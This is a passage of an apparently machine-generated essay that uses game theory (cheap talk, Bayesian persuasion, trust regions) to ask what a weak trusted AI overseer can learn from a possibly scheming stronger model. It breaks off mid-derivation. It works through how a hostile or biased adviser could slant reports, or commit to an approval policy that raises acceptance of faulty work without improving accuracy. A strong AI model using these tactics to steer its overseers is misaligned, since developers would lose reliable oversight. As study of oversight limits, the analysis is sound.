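# What a trusted weak model can safely learn from an untrusted strong model's advice

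## What does it mean to learn safely from an adviser one does not trust?

Economists have studied advice from better-informed parties with different aims since the early 1980s. A few years later, computer scientists began to ask a related question: what can a weak but honest verifier learn from a powerful prover that may lie? The same problem now arises between AI models. A developer may have a strong model write code or answer a question, and have a weaker model read the result and decide whether to use it. Developers may trust the weaker model more because it is less able to scheme, meaning to pursue aims of its own while seeming to cooperate. Trust in this sense concerns honesty and has little to do with competence, and the gap in competence makes oversight less reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests whether a debate between models helps a weaker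 judge to grade a stronger model's answers, cites measurements across four games in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### The game and its terms

The standard model of advice is the sender-receiver game. An adviser, called the sender, observes a fact, called the state, that the receiver needs but cannot see. The receiver starts with only a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible states. The sender sends a message, the receiver reads it and chooses an action, and each gets a payoff that depends on the state and the action. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, defines the game by its states, its actions, the prior, and the payoff functions u_S(θ, a) for the sender and u_R(θ, a) for the receiver, where θ is the state and a is the action. What an adviser "wants" is shorthand for its payoff function, and the theory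 does not require a model to have desires.

The message does not directly affect either party's payoff, commits nobody to anything, and cannot be checked. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Geffner gives the example of a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective and gains from a sale either way. A customer who would gladly buy a sound product may walk away, because the shopkeeper would recommend it even if it were defective.

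Cheap talk can still be informative, depending on the speaker's incentives. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally enjoys only the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the employer has no reason to doubt her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, because she would make it either way.

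The rest of the argument uses a small example. The strong model advises on a piece of work that is either good or faulty, and the weak model accepts or rejects the work. Five percent of the work is faulty. The weak model earns 1 for accepting good work, loses 10 for accepting faulty work, and earns 0 for rejecting either. If it ignores all advice, it does best to accept everything, which earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 per item on average. A weak model that always knew the truth would reject only the faulty work and earn 0.95 on average, so information is worth at most 0.5 per item. If the weak model puts probability q on a fault, accepting earns (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q on average, so it should reject once q passes 1/11, or about 9.1 percent.

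A message matters if it moves the receiver's probability of a fault across that threshold. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the receiver's probabilities after reading the message, by weighting each state's prior by how often the adviser sends that message in that state. Suppose the adviser flags 80 percent of faulty items and 10 percent of good ones. Flagged faulty items then make up 4 percent of all work and flagged good items 9.5 percent, so a flag raises the probability of a fault from 5 percent to 4/13.5, about 30 percent. The receiver rejects flagged items, accepts the rest and earns 0.855 − 0.1 = 0.755. Now suppose the adviser flags only 10 percent of faulty items and 8 percent of good ones. A flag then raises the probability of a fault to only about 6 percent, and the receiver still accepts the work, so the flag is informative but does not increase the receiver's earnings.

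All of this requires the receiver to know the adviser's strategy, meaning how often it sends each message in each state. A flag has no meaning apart from that strategy. As Farrell and Rabin point out, Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer understood the code.

Game theorists supply the missing knowledge by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither party gains by changing only its own. The usual version for these games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives its three conditions. Each message the adviser sends must be its best choice given how the receiver responds, and each response must be the receiver's best choice given its posterior. The posterior must also follow from Bayes' rule after any message the adviser actually sends. After a message the adviser never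 sends, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the receiver may believe anything.

A babbling equilibrium always exists, and a fall 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare checks it step by step. The adviser sends the same message in every state, so the receiver learns nothing from it, keeps its prior and does what it would have done alone, which in the example means accepting. The receiver would respond to any other message in the same way. The adviser therefore gains nothing by saying something else, and the receiver gains nothing by listening.

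Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd as a prediction when the parties share a language and an interest in the right decision, as Sally and her employer do when she enjoys only the job that suits her. That seems right, so we can infer little about whether advice will work from the existence of a babbling equilibrium. The babbling payoff is still a useful benchmark. It is 0.45 in the example, and the receiver can secure it without help. Geffner proves that the babbling payoff is still the most a receiver can guarantee itself, even if it can promise payments that depend on the outcome.

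### Weak in what way, and advised by whom

A receiver can be weak because it knows less or because it computes less. A receiver that knows less may lack a log or test result that the adviser has seen, and no amount of thought would reveal it. As an example of a receiver that computes less, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, describe a weaker, trusted system that must judge whether a stronger system's code meets its specification. The weaker system has both the code and the specification, which together determine the answer, but it cannot work the answer out. If it assigns a probability of 5 percent, that number reflects its own limits more than any randomness in the world.

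The sender-receiver game represents a missing fact and a missing calculation in the same way, as a state and a prior, but the two have different remedies. The receiver has to get a missing fact from a source such as a record, another witness or a later outcome. The adviser itself can fill in a missing calculation if it supplies steps that the receiver can follow but could not find itself, and interactive proofs build on this. Pairs of real models will often have both gaps.

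Assumptions about the adviser also differ. In the MIT lecture, the adviser has a known bias b. The state is a number t between 0 and 1, and the receiver wants its decision to equal t, while the adviser wants it to equal t + b. Both agree that a higher state calls for a higher decision, and when b is small enough, the adviser can credibly report which interval the state lies in. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) instead assume an adviser of unknown type. It reports honestly with a known probability α and otherwise may send any message, so a cautious receiver takes reports at face value only inside a "trust region" of beliefs. The extreme case is an adviser that is an outright enemy, with a payoff that is the negative of the receiver's (u_S = −u_R).

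A developer rarely knows which of these advisers a given strong model resembles. A model trained toward a slightly wrong goal resembles the biased adviser, except that nobody can state its bias b. The adviser of unknown type probably comes closest to the developer's position, although someone still has to choose a value for α. The enemy is useful mainly as a limiting case, because any outcome a receiver can guarantee itself against an enemy is also guaranteed against any other adviser.

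### Three meanings of "safe"

Advice is safe *on average* if a receiver that listens expects to earn no less than one that ignores it. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that this holds for a single decision-maker facing nature, and *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) gives a short proof. Whatever the receiver learns, it can still take the action it would have taken without the advice, and it switches only when another action has a higher expected payoff under its posterior. Averaged over everything it might learn, the receiver therefore earns at least as much as it would have by ignoring the advice.

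The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's actions do not alter the probabilities of the states. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this condition and notes that it sometimes fails in games. The accept-or-reject example meets it only because 5 percent of the work is faulty whatever the receiver does. If the strong model also produced the work and knew that the receiver accepted everything, it could put in more faults, and 0.45 would no longer be a floor. The receiver must also be right about the adviser's strategy, because it will do much worse than 0.45 if it mistakes an enemy for an honest adviser.

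Learning from an adviser is safe *in the worst case* if the receiver does at least as well as it would by ignoring the advice, whatever the adviser does. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI choose which patients to treat without knowing whether it is trying to maximize or minimize the designer's payoff. The paper plots each policy's best-case payoff against its worst-case payoff. The policies range from "distrust," where the designer ignores the AI, to "reliance." In the paper's benchmark, a treatment that works earns 1, a treatment that fails loses 1, and the designer fixes how many people in each group to treat. Any increase in the best-case payoff then lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount. In the accept-or-reject example, the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. A receiver that follows an honest adviser earns 0.95, which is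 0.5 more than it would earn by ignoring the advice. If the adviser is an enemy that calls good work faulty and faulty work good, the receiver rejects all the good work, accepts all the faulty work and earns −0.5, which is 0.95 less than it would earn by ignoring the advice.

Computer scientists mostly mean that the chance of *accepting a falsehood* is bounded, and they call such a bound soundness. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, design a review in which the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level δ, whatever strategy the prover follows. The guarantee comes from how claims are tested. Suppose a conference schedule must meet J requirements, and an organizer picks one at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict then fails with probability at least 1/J, no matter how persuasively a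 model defends it. The bound applies to each false claim separately and does not depend on how common false claims are.

The three meanings come apart even in the small example:

| Receiver's rule | Earnings with an honest adviser | Earnings with an enemy | Share of faulty work accepted with an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.45 | 0.45 | all |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | none |
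| Do as the adviser says | 0.95 | −0.5 | all |

Accepting everything is safe on average and in the worst case, because it is the same as ignoring the advice, but it lets through every fault. Rejecting everything is perfectly sound but gives up 0.45 per item. Soundness therefore needs to be paired with completeness, a lower limit on the chance that a true claim passes when the adviser is honest. Suppose a test passes faulty work with probability at most δ and an honest adviser's good work with probability at least 1 − γ. With an honest adviser, a receiver that accepts exactly what passes then earns at least 0.95(1 − γ) − 0.5δ per item, which is at least 0.805 when both error rates are 10 percent. But a hostile adviser can withhold the help that good work needs to pass and push the earnings down to −0.05. A sound test that rejects by default can therefore leave the receiver worse off than if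 it had never asked for advice. Which meaning of safety should govern depends on the stakes. An average is a reasonable guide over thousands of small decisions, but a poor one where a single accepted fault does damage that later successes can't make up for.

### Why an enemy's advice adds nothing

Suppose the adviser is an enemy and the receiver can check nothing. Then the receiver earns exactly 0.45 in every equilibrium, the same as it would without advice. The receiver can always ignore the messages and accept, so it earns at least 0.45. If it earned more, the adviser could lower the receiver's payoff by sending the same message in every state. The receiver's response would then be unrelated to the truth, and such a response earns at most 0.45, the payoff of the best fixed action.

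The receiver cannot protect itself by doing the opposite of what an enemy recommends, because an enemy facing such a receiver would tell the truth, and the receiver would again accept all the faulty work and reject all the good. Randomizing does not help either. Suppose the receiver accepts with probability x when the adviser says "good" and with probability y when it says "faulty." The enemy sends whichever message makes acceptance less likely when the work is good, and the other when it is faulty, which leaves the receiver with an expected payoff of 0.95 × min(x, y) − 0.5 × max(x, y). This reaches 0.45, the payoff from accepting everything, only if x and y are both 1. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, prove more generally that in any cheap-talk game, if some message leads the receiver away from the actions that are best under its prior, an adviser can send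 that message in every state and leave the receiver strictly worse off than if it had not listened. Committing to a rule in advance does not help, because the calculation already lets the receiver choose the best rule.

The result applies only in equilibrium, and an adversary that plays badly can be very informative. If it always lied and the receiver knew this, the receiver would get the full 0.95. Nobody should count on a model more capable than its judge to make that mistake.

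Wolitzky notes that the result does not extend to every game in which the two parties rank the actions in opposite orders but one side's gains do not mirror the other's losses. With only two actions, however, opposite rankings are enough for the result to hold. For example, an adviser that wants faulty work accepted and good work rejected would save its most persuasive message for faulty work, and the receiver would learn to reject work that came with that message.

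An adviser's recommendations can be useless even if it means the receiver no harm. Suppose the adviser simply wants every item accepted, like Geffner's shopkeeper, and agrees with the receiver on 95 percent of the work. If any message made acceptance more likely, the adviser would attach it to good and faulty items alike, so nothing it says can change the decision, and the receiver is back at 0.45. Its recommendation could affect the decision only if some faults were bad enough that the adviser, too, would rather see the work rejected.

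## How much gets through when the adviser's bias is known?

If an adviser wants every item accepted, its advice about any single item isn't credible. Advice can convey more when the adviser and receiver partly agree, which is usually studied by making the decision a matter of degree. Suppose the strong model, as adviser, knows what share t of a computing budget a job needs, and the weak model, as receiver, must decide what share a to grant. Before getting advice, the receiver considers every value of t between 0 and 1 equally likely. The receiver's loss is (a − t)². The adviser prefers to grant somewhat more than the job needs, by a known bias b, so its loss is (a − t − b)².

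Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved a general class of games that includes this one. In every equilibrium, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the adviser can reveal. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in part of the original proof, and the theorem still holds. When the state is uniformly distributed and losses are squared, deriving the whole result requires only school algebra.

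### Why exact reports unravel

If b = 0.04 and the receiver believes whatever number it hears, an adviser that sees t = 0.50 will report 0.54 and get the action it likes best. A receiver that expects this will subtract 0.04 from every report, so the adviser will report 0.58, and so on. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in slides for *Comparative Cheap Talk*, describe this cycle of exaggeration and discounting, which continues until communication breaks down.

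Vague messages remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high," and the weak model responds with 0.2 to "low" and 0.7 to "high." An adviser that wants 0.24 then does better to say "low."

The same logic allows complete honesty when the possible states are few and far apart. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the bias is 3/16, an adviser in state 0 would claim to be in state 1/4, because the receiver's action would then miss the adviser's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If the bias is 1/8 or less, the nearest lie overshoots that ideal by at least as much as the truth falls short, so the adviser has no reason to lie. An adviser may therefore be completely honest with a receiver that needs only a rough answer.

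### How long the intervals are

Suppose the receiver takes two different actions in some equilibrium, a and a′, with a below a′. The adviser prefers whichever is closer to t + b. It is indifferent at the state t* where t* + b lies exactly halfway between the two actions, and it prefers a below t* and a′ above t*. In equilibrium, the adviser sends the message that leads to the action it prefers, so the states that lead to any one action form an interval.

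The actions must also be at least 2b apart. The receiver's best action is the average of the states that lead to it, so a is at most t*. The midpoint between a and a′ is t* + b, so a is at least b below the midpoint and a′ is the same distance above it. Only a limited number of actions that far apart fit between 0 and 1, which limits the number of intervals.

Now take two neighboring intervals. The receiver responds to each with its midpoint. At the boundary between them, the lower action is half the lower interval away from the state, and so half the lower interval *plus* b away from what the adviser wants. The upper action is half the upper interval *minus* b away from it. Setting the two distances equal gives

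upper length = lower length + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or NL + 2bN(N − 1), and this total must equal 1. A positive L exists only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest number of intervals is therefore

N = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

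For b = 0.04, four intervals satisfy the condition, since 2 × 0.04 × 12 = 0.96, but five do not. The lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, with boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. At the 0.18 boundary, the adviser wants 0.22 and is indifferent between the two actions on offer, 0.095 and 0.345, because both are 0.125 away.

The interval lengths determine the receiver's loss. Guessing the midpoint of an interval of length ℓ gives an average squared error of ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the total loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. For b = 0.04, this is about 0.0132. With no information, there is one interval of length 1 and the loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833, so the adviser's messages remove about 84 percent of the loss.

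The gain shrinks quickly as the bias grows. At b = 0.12 only two intervals fit, with lengths 0.26 and 0.74, and the loss rises to about 0.0352. At b = 0.2 the lengths are 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is about 0.061. Two intervals require 4b < 1, so from b = 1/4 upward the adviser can tell the receiver nothing it should believe, even though both still agree that a needier job should get more.

The receiver loses much more than the bias itself would suggest. If the adviser made the decision, the receiver would lose only b². At b = 0.04 that is 0.0016, an eighth of what the receiver loses by listening to the adviser and then deciding for itself. The case for delegation starts from this comparison.

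The lengths also give a receiver reason to put more weight on statements that go against the adviser's known bias, and in this model b determines the exact weight. This adviser always wants more, and it is most precise when it says that a job needs very little. In the example, its lowest message narrows the state to a hundredth of the range, while its highest covers almost half.

### Many equilibria, and the case for the most informative one

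When b = 0.04, there are equilibria with one, two, three and four intervals, but none with more. The one-interval equilibrium is babbling.

| Intervals | Lengths | Receiver's loss | Action when the state is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.0224 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.333, 0.493 | 0.0135 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.005 |

Most of the benefit comes from splitting the range into two intervals, and going from three intervals to four adds almost nothing. In practice, the main concern is whether the parties avoid babbling, where the advice carries no information.

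As Wolitzky notes, the adviser's expected loss in each of these equilibria equals the receiver's loss plus b², so both parties rank the equilibria in the same order before the adviser learns the state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this a convincing reason to expect the best equilibrium, because the agreement ends once the adviser knows the state. In state 0.46, for example, the adviser wants an action of 0.50, which is exactly what babbling produces. The usual ways of ruling out equilibria do not help either, because they restrict what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message. When messages don't directly affect either party's payoff, an equilibrium can use every message, so none is unexpected.

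Chen and colleagues propose a different test, called "no incentive to separate." An equilibrium passes if the adviser in the lowest state does at least as well as it would if it could prove that state to the receiver. An adviser with an upward bias has little reason to understate the state, so the receiver might as well believe it when it reports the lowest one. In the example, an adviser in state 0 wants an action of 0.04. Proving its state would get it an action of 0, which is 0.04 too low, so it does at least as well with any action from 0 to 0.08. Only the last row of the table passes. More generally, with a uniform state and squared losses, an equilibrium fails the test when its first interval is longer than 4b, which is also exactly when an equilibrium with one more interval exists.

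Two small changes to the game lead to the same test. In one, there is some chance that the adviser always tells the truth and some chance that the receiver takes every message literally. In the other, lying carries a small penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that as these chances or penalties shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain pass the test. Both proofs also require the adviser to send higher messages in higher states, and the proof for lying penalties requires the receiver to respond to higher messages with higher actions. Without such a restriction, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, a small chance of honesty and credulity can fail to rule out any equilibrium. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, also restrict both players to such monotonic strategies. They find that repeatedly deleting dominated strategies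 leaves a single informative equilibrium, and that players who keep adjusting to each other's latest strategy converge to it.

A model that has had some training in honesty could plausibly be slightly averse to lying, so the most informative equilibrium seems a fair forecast for a mildly biased adviser. Experiments are needed to tell whether language models actually play this way.

A more serious worry is that the receiver may be wrong about b. Suppose it expects a bias of 0.04 and answers the four messages with the four midpoints, but the adviser's true bias is 0.25. The adviser never uses the two lowest messages and sends the highest one in every state above 0.30. The receiver's loss is about 0.050, much more than the 0.0132 it expected but still less than if it had ignored the advice. If the true bias is 0.5, the loss is about 0.127, and the receiver would have been better off ignoring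 the advice.

### Credible comparisons from an adviser that always wants the same thing

An adviser that wants a sale whatever the facts, like the shopkeeper, is useless on a single accept-or-reject question, but it may still be able to compare options honestly.

A small change to the accept-or-reject example shows this. Suppose the strong model submits two candidate solutions to the same task. Each is faulty with probability 5 percent, independently of the other, and the weak model can accept at most one. The strong model wants one of them accepted and does not care which, so it has no reason to misstate which is better, and the weak model can accept whichever one it names. That choice is faulty only when both are, which happens 0.25 percent of the time, so the weak model earns 0.9975 − 10 × 0.0025, or about 0.97. If the weak model picked for itself, it would earn 0.45. The strong model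 could not credibly report that both candidates are faulty, but the weak model loses little without that report.

In an example of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's that Wolitzky works through, saying which of two options is better helps the adviser as well as the person advised. A seller has two goods, and the value of each to the buyer is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The buyer also has an outside option, whose value is drawn the same way and known only to the buyer. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is also better off.

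The adviser may care more about one issue than another. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) considers a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. The network wants its audience to think both are serious, but it cares four times as much about the first. If the audience took "the first is worse" literally, the network would always say it. The audience can correct for this by interpreting the claim differently.

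The possible pairs of scandals can be drawn as points in a square, with a line through its center. The network says which side of the line the truth lies on. When the line is the diagonal, the network prefers the message that plays up the first scandal. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two messages and reverses the preference, so at some angle in between, the network must be indifferent. If the audience starts with an estimate of 0.50 for each scandal, this happens when playing up the first moves the estimates to about 0.56 and 0.26, and playing up the second moves them to about 0.44 and 0.74. At that angle, playing up the first scandal lowers the estimate for the second so much that the network gains nothing by lying.

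Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that when the state has at least two dimensions, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser's messages affect the receiver's estimates. This holds for any prior and for any adviser preferences that are continuous, known, and independent of the state. If the preferences are also linear, as in the scandal example, repeating the construction can reveal almost everything about all but one of the dimensions, leaving out only the direction in which the adviser wants to push. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) show that an adviser whose ideal action does depend on the state can also credibly rank several issues, even when it disagrees strongly with the receiver about how large each action should be. The strong model that inflates every budget request might still rank the jobs honestly by need.

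An adviser with a known favorite among the options can still give useful advice. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give the example of a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and one is bad, with equal probability. The think tank earns 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker passes reform 1, and 0 if neither passes. The lawmaker passes a reform only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be the good one. Full honesty fails because if the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Partial honesty can work. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad, and otherwise recommends reform 1. A recommendation of reform 1 is then always right, so the lawmaker follows it. A recommendation of reform 2 is right 75 percent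 of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing it and passing neither, and the lawmaker follows it half the time. Either recommendation earns the think tank 1 on average, so it has no reason to deviate.

Lipnowski and Ravid show that this works in general. An adviser of this kind can gain credibility by making its most self-serving message less informative, until that message benefits it no more than the others do. The receiver learns less as a result. In Wolitzky's version of the example, the lawmaker earns 1/3 for passing the good reform and loses 1 for passing the bad one. In equilibrium, the lawmaker gets 1/9, a third of what it would get with full information, and all of it comes from the times when the think tank recommends the reform it likes less.

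These results are fragile because they depend on the adviser being exactly indifferent. If the adviser in the two-solution example slightly prefers one solution for reasons unrelated to quality, and the receiver doesn't know which one or how strongly, the adviser recommends its favorite every time. The recommendation then carries no information about faults, and the receiver is back at 0.45. Diehl and Kuzmics proved a general version of this in 2021. According to both *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) and *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023), they showed that none of the informative equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's setting survives slight uncertainty of this sort about the adviser's preferences.

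Chakraborty and Harbaugh had offered some reassurance on this point. If the adviser's preferences come from a short list of possibilities, and there are more issues than possibilities, then some comparison leaves every possible adviser indifferent. The receiver can also still learn from an adviser of the expected type if unusual preferences are rare enough. Both conditions limit the uncertainty about the adviser's preferences, and it is hard to see how a developer would establish either for a model whose goals came out of training. Asking the adviser to compare options is probably worthwhile when nothing suggests that it favors one, but it is poor protection against an adviser that may have planted something in one of them.

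### What changes if the adviser's policy is fixed in advance

So far, the adviser has chosen its message after seeing the state. But a deployed model's weights don't change between queries, so its policy, the rule that turns states into messages, is arguably fixed before any case comes up. If the receiver also knows this policy, the adviser has commitment, and Bayesian persuasion is the theory of what it can then achieve.

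The leading example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The judge earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3. Under cheap talk, the prosecutor would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would acquit them all.

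If the prosecutor chooses an investigation in advance and is legally required to report whatever it finds, the best choice is one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The conviction rate rises from zero to 60 percent, even though the judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

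The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone gives the right verdict 70 percent of the time. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts the 30 percent who are guilty and correctly acquits another 40 percent, which is also 70 percent in total. The messages contain real information, but the prosecutor has designed the investigation to change some verdicts without making them more accurate overall.

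The same thing can happen to a weak model that reviews work. If 20 percent of the work is faulty, rather than 5, the receiver should reject everything by default, since accepting everything would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 per item. An adviser that wants acceptance can commit to approving all the good work and 40 percent of the faulty work. Approved items are then faulty with probability 0.08/0.88 = 1/11, the highest rate at which the receiver is willing to accept them. The share of work accepted rises from zero to 88 percent, but the receiver still earns zero. Because the adviser's approvals are right 10 times out of 11, the receiver might well conclude that the advice is valuable.

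Commitment usually benefits the adviser. Lipnowski and Ravid study an adviser whose preferences do not depend on the state. They show that with finitely many states and actions, and for all but a negligible set of priors, such an adviser gains strictly from commitment unless cheap talk alone already gives it its best feasible outcome. In their example, commitment raises the think tank's payoff from 1 to 5/3, while the lawmaker's stays at 1/9. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) considers a wider range of preferences and finds that, with two actions and many states, commitment benefits the adviser in about three-quarters of cases.

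Whether frozen weights amount to commitment is less clear. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser cannot distort or hide a result once it is in, and that the receiver knows how the adviser produced it. Fixed weights guarantee neither condition. The fixed rule may be to work out, in each new case, which message would be most useful to send, and then the model behaves like any other adviser engaged in cheap talk. The receiver would also have to know how often the model sends each message in each state, and access to the weights does not provide that knowledge in a usable form. Even where commitment is real, it benefits whoever picks the rule. A developer who could pick the rule would pick honesty, but if training has in effect picked the rule that best serves a misaligned goal, the prosecutor's example is the relevant one.

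### A ceiling on what the receiver can gain

The prosecutor example involves a single yes-or-no question. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much better a receiver can do when there are many. In its model, the state is a string of n bits. The receiver guesses every bit and earns 1 for each correct guess. The adviser sees the string, commits to a policy, and earns 1 for each bit the receiver guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. For example, each bit could record whether a piece of work is good (1) or not (0), with an adviser that wants every piece approved.

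Let R₀ be what the receiver earns from its prior alone, by guessing the more likely value of each bit. R₀ is at least n/2. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the adviser uses a policy that is best for itself, the receiver earns at most (n + R₀)/2. The advice therefore closes at most half the gap between R₀ and a perfect score, and the receiver never earns more than 3/2 of what it would have earned alone. This is an upper limit, despite the word "guarantees" in the paper's title. It assumes that when several policies are equally good for the adviser, it uses the one that is best for the receiver.

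The proof limits the receiver's payoff by bounding the sum of the receiver's and adviser's payoffs. For each bit, the sum is at most 2 if the bit is 1. If the bit is 0, the sum is exactly 1, because only the receiver scores on a guess of 0 and only the adviser scores on a guess of 1. The expected total over the string is therefore at most n + P, where P is the expected number of 1s. The receiver's expected payoff can be no more than n + P minus what the adviser can secure for itself.

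Yachbes and Tardos then give a policy that works well for the adviser. The adviser draws a second, fake string at random from the prior and shows the receiver both strings without saying which is real, so each is equally likely to be the real one. The receiver is willing to guess 1 wherever at least one of the strings has a 1, because the chance that the real bit is 1 is then at least one half. If a bit is 1 with prior probability p, the receiver guesses 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p².

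No policy can raise that probability above min(2p, 1), because a guess of 1 must be right at least half the time. The adviser would get p by revealing everything. Algebra shows that the two-string policy always gets the adviser at least halfway from p to the maximum. An optimal policy does at least as well, so subtracting the adviser's share from n + P leaves the receiver with at most (n + R₀)/2.

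If the bits are independent, the receiver gains nothing from the advice. The adviser can use the prosecutor's strategy on each bit separately, which gives the adviser the maximum on every bit and leaves the receiver with exactly R₀. If the bits are slightly dependent, the receiver can gain only a little. Suppose every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities. Then the gain is at most ηn, so at η = 0.05 the advice adds at most one correct guess for every twenty bits.

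Stronger correlations between bits can help the receiver guess more of them correctly, because a message that makes one bit look good may reveal another. Yachbes and Tardos give a six-bit example with only six possible strings. From the prior alone, the receiver gets 3.1 bits right on average. Because of the correlations, the adviser can get the receiver to guess at most 5 ones, compared with 5.8 if the bits were independent with the same probabilities. The receiver then gets 3.9 bits right, about 1.26 times (39/31) as many as from the prior alone. The best possible constant is therefore between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is not yet known.

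If the receiver can choose what to ask, the contrast between independent and correlated bits is probably the most useful part of the result. This adviser can slant its answer on each item separately when the items are unrelated. But if the items share a cause, such as several functions that depend on the same library, its approval of one may reveal something about the rest.

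## What if the adviser is either honest or hostile, and the receiver cannot tell which?

The results about biased advisers require the receiver to know the bias. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the receiver instead knows α, the probability that the adviser is honest. The adviser sees some evidence and forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. An honest adviser reports this belief truthfully. The receiver may also have evidence of its own.

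The receiver assumes nothing about how a dishonest adviser would behave, so it scores each rule for using reports as

α × (average payoff with an honest adviser) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff that any false reporting could cause),

and picks the rule with the highest score. This treats the dishonest adviser as hostile. Dworczak and Smolin stress that the hostility stands for what the receiver cannot rule out, and that they do not predict malice. Whatever a dishonest adviser does, the receiver earns at least the score on average. The rule is not safe in the worst case, however, because it accepts some loss with a hostile adviser in exchange for a gain with an honest one.

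### Which reports to believe

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to setting a trust region. The receiver takes reports inside the region at face value and combines them with its own evidence by Bayes' rule. If a report lies outside, the receiver acts as if the adviser had reported the nearest belief inside. The distance between two beliefs is the payoff the receiver would lose by acting on one when the other was correct.

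The rule follows from how each kind of adviser affects which response the receiver chooses. If the adviser is honest, the receiver can choose the response that best fits the reported belief. A hostile adviser steers the receiver to the response that fits the adviser's real belief worst, which is always at the edge of the set of possible responses. A hostile adviser never uses responses in the middle, so the receiver can add them without risk. Extending the edges helps the receiver if the adviser is honest but gives a hostile adviser more damaging options, and α determines how far to extend them.

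Moderate reports get through exactly and only extreme ones lose information, whereas every message is vague when the adviser has a known bias. With two states, the reports that get through exactly form an interval around the prior. With more states, they still form a single connected region, but its shape can be irregular.

Dworczak and Smolin show that the receiver gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance, even though a receiver that hears "99 percent" may be tempted to act on 99 percent. When the possible beliefs and the receiver's possible evidence are finite in number, there is an equilibrium in which the hostile adviser spreads its lies across the extreme reports that an honest adviser would also send. It chooses the proportions so that a receiver who applies Bayes' rule to any extreme report arrives at a belief on the edge of the region. A receiver that expects this and updates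 its beliefs accordingly will follow the optimal rule without having committed to it.

### How wide the region is

Suppose the state is 0 or 1, each with prior probability 1/2. The receiver picks a number and loses the square of the distance between that number and the state, so its best choice is its probability that the state is 1. With no advice, it picks 1/2 and loses 0.25. The adviser has better but imperfect evidence, and its probability that the state is 1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the receiver knew the adviser's probability, its average loss would be 1/6, or about 0.167.

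By symmetry, the trust region runs from some x up to 1 − x. A hostile adviser that thinks the state is probably 1 does the most damage by sending a low report, which moves the receiver to x. Reports below x therefore have two sources. An honest adviser sends them when its belief is below x, which has probability αx, and its average belief is then x/2. A hostile adviser sends them when its belief is above 1/2, which has probability (1 − α)/2, and its average belief is then 3/4. In equilibrium the average over both sources must be x itself:

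αx × x/2 + (1 − α)/2 × 3/4 = x × [αx + (1 − α)/2].

This simplifies to
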